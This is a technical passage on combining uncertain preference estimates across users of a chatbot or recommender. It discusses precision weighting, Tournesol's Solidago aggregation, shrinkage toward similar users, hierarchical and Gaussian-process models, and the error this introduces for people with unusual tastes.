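A similar rule applies to votes about a fact. *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2020) describes three students judging whether a suspect is guilty. One is 76% confident that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% confident that the suspect is guilty. A simple majority vote would convict. The optimal rule weights each vote by log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the voter's confidence. The first student's vote then has a weight of 1.15 and the others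 have 0.04 each, so the group acquits with 75% confidence.

Meyen and colleagues compared this rule with real discussions by putting 21 students into groups of three. Each student saw a different sequence of red and blue disks produced by the same simulated coin and had to judge whether the coin was fair. Each group then discussed the question and gave a joint answer. Confidence-weighted votes were as accurate as the real groups, while simple majority votes were less accurate. The real groups weighted their members somewhat more equally than the optimal rule does.

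The rule assumes that exactly one option is correct, that the voters form their judgements independently, and that their stated confidences are accurate. The experiment was built to satisfy all three assumptions, but the first fails for Ana and Ben. If she would be better off with the short draft and he with the long one, neither is mistaken, and there is no single true value between +0.4 and −0.6 to estimate from their answers.

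The chatbot can try to maximise the pair's total utility. The expected total difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, whatever the variances, for the same reason that the spread of Ana's samples didn't change the best choice when she was the only reader. If the estimates are posterior means, sending the short draft because of precision weighting lowers the pair's expected total utility by 0.2. With independent Gaussian uncertainty, the long draft has about a 57% chance of giving the higher total, which is weak evidence in its favour.

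Some problems lie between these two cases. Suppose Ana and Ben are a sample from a large workforce, and the chatbot needs to estimate what the average worker would prefer. Each person's estimated utility is then also an estimate of that average, with error from two sources: the chatbot's uncertainty about the person, and the person's difference from the average. If these differences have a variance of τ² across the workforce, the best voting weight for estimating the average is 1/(variance + τ²). With τ² = 0 this is ordinary precision weighting, and the weights become more equal as people's tastes differ more. With τ² = 4, they are 0.235 for Ana and 0.200 for Ben, and the chatbot goes back to the long draft.

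Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study formulas that combine individual utilities into a single measure of how well a group is doing. For d people with positive utilities u_i, the measure is

M = (v_1 u_1^p + … + v_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

where the voting weights v_i sum to 1 and p says how much inequality matters. With p = 1 this is the weighted average. As p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility in the group. Equal say means a weight of 1/d for each person. The weight expresses a person's impact on the decision, so a designer who puts precision there changes whose interests count, when all that has changed is how much the system knows about them.

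For any value of p other than 1, uncertainty can matter even if everyone has equal weight. Suppose one draft gives Ana a utility of 2 and gives Ben either 1 or 3, with equal probability. A second draft gives each of them 1.8. The first has the higher expected utility for both people. But the lower of the two utilities averages 1.5 under the first draft and 1.8 under the second, so a group that cares only about its worst-off member would choose the second. Here uncertainty about Ben makes the choice more cautious on his behalf, but the result is a draft that both readers would expect to like less.

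### Weighting that nobody chose

A system can give uncertain users less say without having a rule for doing so. Suppose it scales every sampled weight vector to length 1, averages each person's vectors, and adds the averages together. More uncertain users have shorter averages. If Ben's samples lie 60 degrees to either side of their average direction, his average has a length of 0.5. If Ana's has a length of 0.97, as in the earlier calculation, she has almost twice his influence.

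The difference in length is enough to change the decision. If both averages had length 1, the two people's utility differences would be +0.4 and −0.6, which sum to −0.2. With the actual lengths, they are 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.39 and 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30, which sum to +0.09, so the short draft wins instead. A new user whose weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction would have an average of length zero and no influence.

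Rescaling each average back to length 1 can turn a tiny, nearly accidental average into a full-strength preference. When the chatbot doesn't know which draft a new user would prefer, that user's expected gain from either one is small. The shorter vector is the correct expected utility as long as length 1 is the right scale for each sample; otherwise it is an artefact. Designers should therefore decide what a unit of utility means before they average, for example by giving every user's best and worst outcomes the same two values.

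The prior has a similar effect. Suppose each person's difference starts with a Gaussian prior that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. To end up with a mean of −0.6 and a variance of 1, Ben's answers on their own must have pointed to −1.2, which the prior cut in half. Ana's must have pointed to about +0.46, which the prior cut by only an eighth. In this Gaussian case,

posterior mean = contraction × estimate from the answers alone.

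The contractions are 0.5 and 0.875, the same as the confidence scores in the first table. Adding the posterior means with equal weights therefore already weights the raw estimates by confidence. A system that also multiplies the posterior means by confidence or precision discounts Ben's estimates twice for the same lack of data.

Random choices tend to give an estimated utility difference close to zero, so a user who clicks at random has little effect on the result even under equal weights. This weakens a practical argument for down-weighting uncertain users, which is that some of them click at random. Equal weights also avoid penalising people who give few but sincere answers.

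### How Tournesol handles uncertain scores

Tournesol is a participatory research project in which volunteers compare pairs of videos and say which one a recommender should show more often. It combines their answers with software called Solidago. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the documentation for that software, lists separate steps for trust, each user's preference model, voting rights, scaling, aggregation and the final presentation of the scores. Several of these steps use uncertainty, but none turns it into a simple voting weight.

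Contributors can say how strongly they prefer one video, so Solidago uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model. In the form given by Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, the probability of an answer r, when the two videos' scores differ by d, is proportional to f(r) × e^(rd). The function f describes how answers would be distributed if the scores were equal. Solidago's default makes it uniform. If answers run from −1 to 1, the negative log-likelihood of one answer is then

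log(sinh(d)/d) − rd,

apart from a constant. A lower value means a better fit.

Solidago gives each score a left and a right uncertainty, which are the distances the score can move down or up before the negative log-likelihood rises by one. A rise of one makes the answers about 2.7 times less probable. For a Gaussian likelihood, that rise occurs 1.4 standard deviations from the best estimate. If Ana compares a new video with one whose score is already settled and answers r = 0.5, the best-fitting difference is 1.8, ignoring the prior. The negative log-likelihood is one higher at −0.9 and at 6.2, so the left uncertainty is 2.7 and the right uncertainty is 4.4.

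If she had given the strongest possible answer, r = 1, the negative log-likelihood would keep falling as d increased, so the right-hand uncertainty would be infinite. We would know that she likes the video at least a certain amount, but not how much more she might like it. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 7 keeps the score itself finite.

Utilities have no natural unit, so different users' scores need a common scale before they are combined. Solidago computes a multiplier and a shift for each user from videos that several users have scored. The multiplier also applies to the user's uncertainties. By default, at most 100 users serve as the reference for this scaling, and each must reach a minimum level of activity, so the least active users don't help set the scale.

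To combine the scores for a video, Solidago looks for a total at which users' upward and downward pulls balance. A user's uncertain score pulls hard only when the total is far from it. One formula with this behaviour is

pull = voting right × distance / √(distance² + uncertainty²),

with the left uncertainty if the total is below the user's score and the right uncertainty if it is above. Take a user with a full voting right and an uncertainty of 4. When the total is 0.5 away from that user's score, the pull is 12% of its maximum. When the total is 3 away, the pull is 60%. With an infinite uncertainty on the relevant side, the pull is zero. Ana's strongest answer would therefore do nothing to lower a total that was already above her score, but it would still raise a total that was below it.

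When all the distances are small, this formula acts like a weighted average in which each weight is one divided by the uncertainty. It reduces an uncertain user's weight less than precision weighting, which divides by the square of the uncertainty. For the weekly summary, it would give Ana twice Ben's weight and a combined difference of about +0.07, so the short draft would still win. When the distances are large, each person has almost full influence and the rule resembles a vote. This protects uncertain users against the worst outcomes, though they still count for less on close decisions. Ben would have nearly as much influence against a total far outside his plausible range as a user whose preferences were well known.

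Users' pulls on the combined score balance at a low quantile of their scores instead of the mean or median. The default quantile is 0.2, so a video needs support from about four fifths of the voting rights to get a high score. Another default setting limits how far one user can move the combined score, which keeps a video's score near zero until enough people have judged it. A low quantile gives dissenters more power than a median would, but an uncertain dissenter whose score is close to the combined score gains little from this.

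### Voting rights and uncertainty

Solidago's voting rights address a different problem, fake accounts. Some accounts start out with trust because of their email domain, and trust spreads from them when users vouch for one another. Accounts with little trust can receive voting rights beyond their trust, but the default settings limit the total extra for each video to 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of the users who scored it. If ten fully trusted people have scored a video, the untrusted accounts share at most 3 extra votes, however many accounts there are. Users who keep their judgement of a video private get half the usual voting right for it.

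A user's voting right depends on who is behind the account, while the uncertainty in their estimated utilities depends on how much their answers reveal. A system that merged the two would be easy to exploit. A program can answer thousands of comparisons with perfect consistency, which would give it a higher precision than any human. A real person who has just joined, and whom several trusted members vouch for, might have infinite uncertainties on most videos. Without a separate check on trust, precision weighting would give the program more influence than this person.

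The page for Tournesol's *Solidago* software package lists two experiments with synthetic data, one on resilience and one on engagement bias. Tests on simulated users can show how well the pipeline recovers their scores and how much bad data changes the result, but they can't determine how much a person who seldom answers should count. That depends on what the total score is for, and an experimenter has to assume an answer before measuring any error.

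Tournesol remains active. On 3 November 2025 it updated its browser extension, which shows the project's recommendations on YouTube's home page. The main developments of 2025 and 2026 are two new models from researchers connected with the project, both designed to learn more from limited data. Solidago's documented default is still a model that learns from comparisons alone.

Precision weighting is easier to defend for Tournesol's scores than for Ana and Ben's summary. Whether a video explains a vaccine accurately is a factual question that many people can judge, some better than others. But how often a recommender should show the video also depends on what viewers want and need, and a contributor's uncertainty is no reason to give their interests less weight.

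### Who loses influence

Uncertainty varies systematically across users. Suppose a company has 70 office workers who have answered 50 comparisons each and 30 van drivers who have answered five each. If precision is proportional to the number of answers and users are weighted by precision, the drivers get 150 of the 3,650 units of weight, or about 4%, although they are 30% of the staff. If the drivers want short messages that they can read at a stop and the office workers want detailed ones, the system will send everybody detailed messages. The drivers may then use it even less.

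The model can also remain uncertain about a user who answers every question. If the user's tastes depend on features the model lacks, their answers can look like noise and leave the weights uncertain. The user then loses influence because the designer chose the wrong features.

One argument for down-weighting is that a poor estimate doesn't represent Ben's interests well either. If the chatbot has his preference backwards, giving him an equal vote helps nobody and makes the result worse for Ana. With a variance of 1, the chance of this is about 27%, but the posterior mean of −0.6 already allows for it. The argument is stronger when a system uses raw estimates, or when a bad prior has pushed an unusual user's estimate towards everyone else's taste. In both cases the remedy is a better estimate, because a smaller voting weight would leave the error in place and give the user less influence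 over the result.

### Better estimates, minimum weights and more questions

Equal say works better when the system learns more from the people who answer least, and one way to do this is to use information about the options. The older generalised Bradley–Terry models give no information about a user's preference for a video that the user has never compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses the videos' features to apply a user's answers to other videos, which improves accuracy most when data are scarce. Under suitable conditions on the features, its models also guarantee that preferring x to y never lowers the score of x relative to y. Many other models, including language models, lack this guarantee. It matters for a user who has given only five answers, because none of them will count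 against the option they chose.

Another way is to accept answers that are easier to give. Comparing two long texts or videos means keeping both in mind at once, while a rating may take a single click. A driver who will never compare two long documents might still rate one of them. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary neutral item. Fitting the model also estimates the neutral level, which puts ratings and comparisons on the same scale. In simulations with a fixed budget for collecting answers, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system concentrated its comparisons on those items.

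A minimum weight is a cruder remedy for designers who want to keep some precision weighting. With a floor of 30%, Ben's share would rise from 20% to 30%, but the combined difference would be 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.10, and the chatbot would still send the short draft. Only a floor above 40% would change the decision, so a floor can look generous and still have no effect. A floor also guarantees every fake account a share, which is why Solidago limits the extra voting rights of untrusted accounts as a group.

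The most direct reply is to use uncertainty to choose whom to ask, and to keep the voting weights equal. With what it knows now, the chatbot would send the long draft. If it could learn Ben's utility difference exactly, it would sometimes find that his preference for the long draft was weak or absent and switch to the short one. Learning Ben's difference would raise expected total utility by about 0.31, compared with about 0.12 for learning Ana's. Answers to real questions are noisy, so the actual gains would be smaller, but the chatbot should clearly start with Ben.

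This places the burden on the people with the least data, who may have answered few questions because they have little time. If answering a question takes more effort for Ben than for Ana, the gain from asking him has to be large enough to justify the extra effort. If he doesn't reply, the chatbot should keep using its best estimate of his interests at full weight, so that he doesn't have to answer in order to be counted.

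### Systems in which people's models vote

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) combines stakeholders' preferences by voting rather than by adding up utilities. Each stakeholder builds a model that represents their views, and the model votes on their behalf. The case study is a service that transports donated food and must balance efficiency against equity when deciding which organisation receives each delivery. Participants included three employees of the service, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers.

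If each model gets one ballot, a participant with an uncertain model has the same vote as anyone else, but this rule doesn't settle whether groups should have equal weight. In the case study, recipients would have 8 of the 23 votes and employees 3. If each of the four groups had a quarter of the vote instead, an employee's ballot would be worth almost three times a recipient's. People can debate which arrangement is fairer based on each group's role and what it stands to lose, without considering how uncertain each model is.

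Ballots don't record how strongly people prefer one draft to another, so Ana and Ben would tie with one vote each, although Ben seems to care more. Splitting each ballot according to the probability that the person prefers each draft is an obvious refinement, but it brings back confidence weighting. With Gaussian uncertainty, Ana has a 79% chance of preferring the short draft and Ben has a 27% chance. The short draft wins with 1.06 votes out of 2 because the chatbot's estimate of Ana's preference is more certain than its estimate of Ben's.

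Researchers studying dilemmas for autonomous vehicles instead gave every respondent formally the same say. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a vector of preference weights for each respondent, then took a plain average of the vectors. Whether respondents had the same influence on that average depends on the lengths of their vectors. Dan's weights were three times Ana's because he answered more consistently, so a plain average of the two would give his preferences three times the influence of hers.

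Having few answers from a person can also make their weight vector longer. When none of their answers conflict, the Bradley–Terry likelihood keeps increasing as the weights grow, and only a prior or a similar penalty limits their size. Someone who answers five questions is much more likely to avoid a conflict than someone who answers fifty. With a weak penalty, the people who answered the fewest questions could end up with the longest vectors and the most influence, the reverse of what happens when the system averages samples of length 1.

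## How can answers from similar users fill the gaps?

A system that has only a few answers from one user may have thousands from others. Suppose Fay has just joined, and the estimate from her own answers is a weight on brevity of 0.9, with a variance of 0.04. Among users who seem similar to her, the weights have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01. If Fay had answered nothing, 0.6 would be the best guess for her. The system has to decide how far her few answers should move that guess.

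Treat both sources as Gaussian. Let m be the estimate from Fay's own answers and s² its variance, and let g be the similar users' average and τ² the variance among them. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, so the most plausible weight w is the one that minimises

(w − m)²/s² + (w − g)²/τ².

Setting the slope to zero gives (w − m)/s² + (w − g)/τ² = 0, and rearranging gives

combined estimate = (1 − λ) × m + λ × g, where λ = s²/(s² + τ²).

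Statisticians call this shrinkage. For Fay, λ is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The precisions add up to 25 + 100 = 125, so the variance falls to 1/125 = 0.008. If more answers reduced s² to 0.0025 and the estimate from Fay's answers alone stayed at 0.9, λ would fall to 0.2 and the combined estimate would rise to 0.84.

Precision weighting makes sense here, unlike in Ana and Ben's case, because both numbers are evidence about Fay's own weight. The effect on decisions can be large. Among A, B and C, A is best for anyone whose weight on brevity exceeds 0.65. Based on Fay's answers alone, there is about an 85% chance that her weight is that high. Based on the combined estimate, the chance is 54%.

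The formula is easy to misuse. If m already includes a prior based on other users, applying the formula shrinks Fay's estimate twice. The spread of other users' estimates also overstates τ², because it includes the errors in those estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 0.03 and the typical error variance is 0.02, real differences between people account for only 0.01. The average is also uncertain when the group is small. With five similar users whose weights are known exactly, τ² should rise by a fifth to 0.012, which moves Fay's estimate to 0.67.

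### From one weight to a whole set of preferences

With several features, m and g become vectors and the variances become covariance matrices, S for Fay's own estimate and T for the differences among similar users. (One weight has to be left out if the weights sum to 1.) The combined estimate is

(S⁻¹ + T⁻¹)⁻¹ × (S⁻¹m + T⁻¹g),

with covariance (S⁻¹ + T⁻¹)⁻¹. The off-diagonal entries of T allow an answer about one feature to change the estimate for another. Suppose the model also records whether an answer uses bullet points. Similar users give bullet points an average weight of 0.2, with a variance of 0.01, and this weight has a correlation of 0.6 with their weight on brevity. Fay has never compared answers that differ in bullet points. Her answers moved her brevity estimate 0.06 above the group's average, so her bullet-point estimate moves 0.6 × 0.06 above its average, to about 0.24.

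The system can also shrink Fay's utilities for whole options toward those of similar users, which helps when utility isn't linear. It then relies little on their answers for options like those Fay has compared, and a lot for the rest. The system must first put the users' utilities on a common scale, as in a group decision. It should shrink one number per option, because shrinking each pair's utility difference separately could give Fay cyclic preferences.

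### Finding similar users

The easiest way to find similar users is to compare their answers to the same questions. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) do this in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* for smart speaker owners, who rate from −1 to 1 how much they approve of sharing data with, for example, their internet provider. The distance between two users is the sum of the differences between their ratings on the items both have rated. To predict a missing rating, they average the ratings of all users within a set distance, adding the next nearest users if needed to reach a minimum number. The distance is undefined for two users who have rated no items in common. It is zero for two users who agree on the only item they have both rated, so they count as closer than two users who almost agree on twenty items.

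We need to take the same care with agreement on pairwise comparisons. Suppose every rate of agreement between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first. If Fay and another user agree on three comparisons out of three, there is a 32% chance that their true rate of agreement is below 75%. If they agree on 27 out of 30, the chance is 3%. Noise in people's answers also limits how often they can agree. The people who repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days agreed with themselves only 68% of the time, so we shouldn't expect two people with identical tastes to agree more often than that on similar questions.

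*CoPL* (2025), a method for personalising language models, builds a graph that links users to the responses they have judged. The graph lets two users with no comparisons in common influence each other's estimates through a third user who shares some with both.

*Similarity of personal preferences* (Ha and Haddawy, 2003) defines the distance between two users as the probability that they disagree about a randomly chosen pair of options. If we leave out pairs of identical options, the distance is 0 for two identical rankings and 1 for a ranking and its reverse. For a user who has answered only a few questions, the method averages the distance over every full ranking consistent with the answers.

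Suppose Greg ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z. If we know nothing about Fay, her distance from Greg is 1/2. If she then says she prefers X to Y, three rankings remain possible for her. They disagree with Greg's on none, one and two of the three pairs, which is one pair on average, so the distance falls to 1/3. If Fay's answer were also all we knew about Greg's preferences, the distance between them would be 0.30, even though we would know exactly the same about both people. Ha and Haddawy defend this nonzero distance because the two people's full rankings may well differ.

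There are too many possible rankings to list, so the method samples them with a Markov chain. At each step, the chain may swap two neighbouring options in the current ranking, unless the swap would contradict something the user has said. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2001) extends the method to choices between gambles by sampling utility functions instead of rankings. Its data came from students who answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. In Ha and Haddawy's later analysis of 38 people, only three gave answers that were all consistent with a single utility function. For the others, Ha and Haddawy added answers in random order and kept those that were consistent with each other, which discards evidence that a model with response noise could have used.

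Ha and Haddawy also describe a film recommender, DIVA, that uses this distance. It finds the most similar user and fills the gaps in a new user's ranking with that person's preferences, without overriding anything the new user has said. DIVA gave better recommendations than an established method that correlates users' numerical ratings, but the two differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that the distance was responsible. Relying on a single similar user passes on that person's unusual preferences, which averaging over several users would reduce.

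### Clusters of known utility functions

Two users can have different weights and still be best served by the same choice. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) therefore measures the distance between two users as their average loss if each followed the other's best strategy, much like the two-way regret used earlier to choose questions. For the choice between A, B and C, brevity weights of 0.7 and 0.6 have a distance of 0.05, while weights of 0.9 and 0.7 differ more but have a distance of 0.

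One study looked at prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where the best choice depends on how a woman feels about miscarriage, abortion and raising a disabled child. The researchers had complete utility functions for 55 people, each covering 22 outcomes. In each age group they considered, only four of the 18 testing strategies were optimal for anyone in the database. They grouped utility functions that were close to each other and built a decision tree that assigns a new patient to a group. The patient answers at most six yes-or-no questions instead of giving the 22 numerical values needed for a full assessment. The questions are also easier, such as whether one outcome is better than another.

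However, the tree doesn't allow for response noise, so one mistaken answer can send a patient down the wrong branch, and the advice comes with no estimate of how likely that is. Ha and Haddawy also object that the distance between two people is zero whenever the same option is clearly best for both, even if they disagree about everything else. That hardly matters for a single medical decision, but it is a problem for a chatbot that will face new choices.

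Chatbots and recommenders can also form clusters while they are still collecting answers. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) describes algorithms that repeatedly offer users pairs of options, group users by their choices and pool the data within each group. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), which uses the same kind of model, assumes that everyone in a cluster has exactly the same reward function. This assumption sets τ² to zero and λ to 1 in the shrinkage formula, so the algorithm ignores Fay's individual tastes once it has assigned her to a cluster.

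### Similarity is uncertain too

If the system has a posterior for each user, it is tempting to compare the posteriors directly. But two users who have both just signed up have identical posteriors, and any measure of the distance between distributions will be zero for them. What matters is how far apart the two people's weights are likely to be. If their posteriors are independent, the expected squared difference is

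(difference between the means)² + variance for the first user + variance for the second.

The expected squared difference between two new users' weights on brevity is 0.17 if every weight from 0 to 1 is equally plausible for each. For two users with the same mean and a variance of 0.001 each, it is 0.002. Comparing posteriors this way prevents a system from treating users as similar just because it knows little about them.

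Users who have given few answers most need help from similar users, but their similar users are also the hardest to identify. Peters and Ketter (2013), in *Towards autonomous decision-making*, give an example with three users and two segments. The two users with more answers belong to different segments, with probabilities of 89% and 84%. The third has given very few answers and has a 62% chance of belonging with the first user and a 38% chance of belonging with the second. A system that picked the likelier segment would ignore that 38%. If the segments averaged 0.8 and 0.3 on some weight, uncertainty about the segment alone would add 0.62 × 0.38 × 0.5² = 0.059 to the variance, which is more than the total variance of Fay's own estimate.

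### Estimating the group and its members together

So far g and τ² have been given in advance. Hierarchical Bayes, which market researchers adopted in the 1990s, estimates them along with everyone's weights. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, explain that people tire after 15 to 20 questions in a survey, too few to estimate each person's preferences separately. Their model has two levels. The lower level is a logistic choice rule like Bradley–Terry, with separate weights for each person. The upper level says how the weights are distributed:

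w_h = Γz_h + ξ_h, where ξ_h is Gaussian with covariance V.

Here z_h lists characteristics of person h, such as age and income, and Γ describes how the average weights depend on them. The matrix V plays the role of T above. A sampler draws each person's weights given their answers and the current Γ and V, then draws Γ and V given everyone's weights, and repeats. The method estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data, and each person's posterior accounts for uncertainty about the group.

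Allenby and Rossi apply this to a regional bank that wanted to sell credit cards outside its own area. Each of 946 bank customers made 13 to 17 paired comparisons, and the model had 14 weights per person. Each comparison traded off two attributes, and nobody saw every attribute, so no one's answers alone could determine all 14 weights. *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* examines how far the number of questions per person can fall below the number of weights to estimate.

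On average, customers disliked an out-of-area bank by 3.8 points of utility. With a low annual fee, 7.5% of the distribution had a very strong preference for the new card (above 10 points), compared with 4.5% with a low interest rate. The low fee did better, even though it was worth less on average (4.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the low rate), because people who valued it also tended to mind less about the bank's location (a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.18 for a low rate). A model of the average customer would not have shown this. The estimates for individuals were still imprecise, and Allenby and Rossi recommend using all the samples for a person instead of one best estimate.

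A model can borrow from other users' answers without sampling. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* shrinks each person's weights towards the population mean by minimising a loss function, and it shrinks them by a different amount than hierarchical Bayes does. *Coordinated Online Learning* (Hirnschall, Singla and colleagues, 2016) keeps a separate learner for each user or task and occasionally adjusts all their estimates to fit a shared constraint. The adjustment weights each learner in proportion to the square root of the number of answers it has received, so learners with more data move less. The adjustment can be infrequent and approximate, which is useful if the data should stay on people's own devices.

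### Models for preferences that aren't linear

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Options with similar features tend to get similar utilities, but the model doesn't fix the shape of the curve in advance. Peters and Ketter use Gaussian processes in their mixed-effect preference model, which writes a person's utility as

utility for the person = utility for their segment + individual deviation.

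The model estimates the segments from people's choices and gives each person a probability of belonging to each segment. The individual deviation allows people in the same segment to have different preferences.

Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, replace segments with a small number of shared functions. The difference in utility between x and y for user u is

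w_u1 × h_1(x, y) + … + w_uD × h_D(x, y).

Every user shares the functions h, and only the weights are personal. With film preferences, one function might capture a taste for thrillers and another a taste for romance. Two people can then share information about thrillers and disagree about romance, which isn't possible if each person belongs to exactly one cluster. (*LoRe* (2025) uses shared reward functions to personalise language models.)

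*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) adds a consensus utility t(x) that applies to everyone, so the shared functions describe only how people differ from it. The consensus helps most with users who have given almost no answers, because some options are popular or unpopular with nearly everyone.

### What borrowing gains with few answers

Simpson and Gurevych tested their model on rankings of sushi. In each test, the model learned from some of each person's pairwise preferences and predicted others. They compared it with a single model for everyone and with a separate model for each person.

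| Answers per person | Single model | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (100 people, 10 kinds of sushi) | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 (5,000 people, 100 kinds) | 65% | 75% | 76% |
| 20 (100 people, 10 kinds) | 65% | 83% | 84% |

The shared model was 4 percentage points more accurate than separate models with five answers per person, but only 1 point more accurate with 20. Its predicted probabilities improved more than its accuracy did. With ten answers, the cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 0.50 for the shared model and 0.60 for the separate ones (always guessing one half would score 0.69). But borrowing from other users already made the full rankings worse at ten answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.60 for the separate models.

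Houlsby and colleagues found larger gains on some other data. With 100 users and 20 answers each, their model mispredicted 16.6% of film preferences, compared with 21.7% for separate models. On data about votes for parties in the 2010 British election, the error rates were 12.3% and 30.0%. An older hierarchical model, which estimates a full Gaussian process for every user, did about as well on films and better on the election, with an error rate of 7.7%. But it was slower to train, taking 19 seconds on the film data compared with four for the model with shared functions.

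Both groups of researchers found that personal details such as age and region predicted taste poorly. A method that used these details to judge which users were similar mispredicted 30.2% of film preferences, which was worse than ignoring other users. Adding such details to the model by Houlsby and colleagues made its predictions worse on all the real datasets. A system that has even a few choices from each person should therefore judge similarity by those choices, unless a test shows that personal details help.

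Peters and Ketter ran their test on people's actual choices instead of pairs derived from rankings. They recruited 80 Americans online and kept the 58 who passed attention checks and took at least three minutes. Each person made ten choices between electricity tariffs from Texas. With fewer than about three choices per person, the separate models did worse than guessing, while the mixed-effect model was about as accurate as a single model for everyone. From three or four choices onwards, the mixed-effect model was significantly better than the single model. Assuming five segments instead of two barely changed accuracy, but it did affect how informative the model's certainty estimates were when there were very few choices.

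Borrowing answers from similar users also works well with carefully chosen questions. In another experiment, Houlsby and colleagues started with five film comparisons from each user and added ten more. The shared model's error was 16.3% when the extra questions were chosen by information gain and 19.5% when they were random. Separate models had an error of 22.5% even with well-chosen questions.

### The pull towards the majority

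All these figures are averages over users, and an average can improve while predictions get worse for people with unusual tastes. Suppose Fay's true weight on brevity is 0.9. Her own answers gave the correct estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Borrowing from similar users moves the estimate away from the truth, to 0.66, yet reduces the standard deviation to 0.09. The system's 90% interval then runs from 0.51 to 0.81, which excludes the true weight.

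This is because the formula for the variance contains s² and τ² but not m or g, so the variance is 0.008 whether Fay's answers agree with the group's average or contradict it. The Gaussian model treats the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 as noise in a few answers, never as a sign that she belongs to a different group.

We can work out who gains and who loses. If a user's true weight is θ, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

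(1 − λ)² × s² + λ² × (θ − g)².

With Fay's numbers, this error is 0.0016 + 0.64 × (θ − 0.6)², while the error from using a person's own answers alone is 0.04. Shrinkage is better when (θ − g)² is less than s² + 2τ², so here it is better for anyone whose weight is within 0.245 of the group average. If the group is Gaussian, almost 99% of its members are that close, and the average squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.008. For someone whose weight is 0.9, the expected squared error rises to 0.059, and a designer who looked only at the average would miss this increase.

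The damage is worse when the unusual users form a group of their own. The estimates for the 30 van drivers with five answers each would all shrink towards an average that mostly reflects the 70 office workers. Giving the drivers an equal say in the decision about message length wouldn't help much if their estimated preferences had already moved towards the office workers'.

Simpson and Gurevych tested their model on 1,442 people who had judged which of two arguments was more convincing. For people with more than 50 training comparisons, the model predicted individual choices better than it did for everyone together (74% against 72%), but the rank correlation was lower (0.27 against 0.33). More data should normally have improved both figures. Simpson and Gurevych suggest that people willing to do more comparisons may differ more from the consensus, in ways the model didn't fully capture, though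 other explanations are possible.

### Borrowing less when the answers conflict

One remedy is a mixture model, which allows for several groups of users. Suppose 90% of users have weights around 0.6 and 10% have weights around 0.9, with a variance of 0.01 within each group. Fay's estimate of 0.9 raises the probability that she belongs to the smaller group from 10% to 21%. Her combined estimate becomes 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.13 that includes the uncertainty about which group she belongs to. This works only if the model has a group that fits her. Allenby and Rossi warn against assuming a few groups of identical users, since dozens of marketing studies found that continuous distributions describe consumers better. A mixture that allows variation within each group, like Peters and Ketter's, partly addresses this objection.

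Another option is to replace the group's Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, in which people far from the average are rare but not almost impossible. As evidence builds up that someone is unusual, the pull towards the average weakens.

A cruder approach is to increase τ² for a user whose answers conflict with the group. If (m − g)² is larger than s² + τ², the system can replace τ² with (m − g)² − s², the value that best explains the gap. For Fay, the new τ² is 0.05, which lowers λ to 0.44.

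The table shows the combined estimate under each approach if the estimate from Fay's own answers stays at 0.9 as it becomes more precise. The t distribution has three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1.

| Variance of her own estimate | Gaussian | Mixture | Student's t | Larger τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.0025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

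The mixture and the t distribution reduce the group's pull on Fay's estimate sooner than the Gaussian does, but they make little difference with very few answers. A few noisy answers can't distinguish an unusual person from an ordinary one whose answers were atypical by chance, and most people are ordinary. Increasing τ² helps Fay most at the start because it gives her own answers more weight relative to the group's. It does the same for about a third of ordinary users, whose answers conflict with the group's by chance, so they lose some of the benefit of borrowing from similar users.

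### Noticing that someone is unusual

A simple check is to divide the gap between a user's own estimate and the group's average by its expected size, √(s² + τ²). For Fay the result is 0.3/0.22 = 1.3, and 18% of ordinary users would have a result at least that large. If the variance of her own estimate fell to 0.0025, the result would be 2.7, which fewer than 1% of ordinary users would reach. To run this check, the system has to keep the estimate from her own answers after combining it with the group's.

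Designers can check for the problem across all users by holding back some of each person's answers and comparing how well the combined model and the person's own model predict them. They can make this comparison separately for people near the average and people far from it. If borrowing improves predictions for people near the average but worsens them for people far from it, τ² is too small or the model lacks a group.

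The system should also show how much of a user's confidence score comes from her own answers. Fay's combined estimate has a contraction of 0.90 relative to a new user's variance of 0.083, which suggests that her preferences are well known. Her own answers account for only 0.52, so much of the apparent certainty comes from other people.

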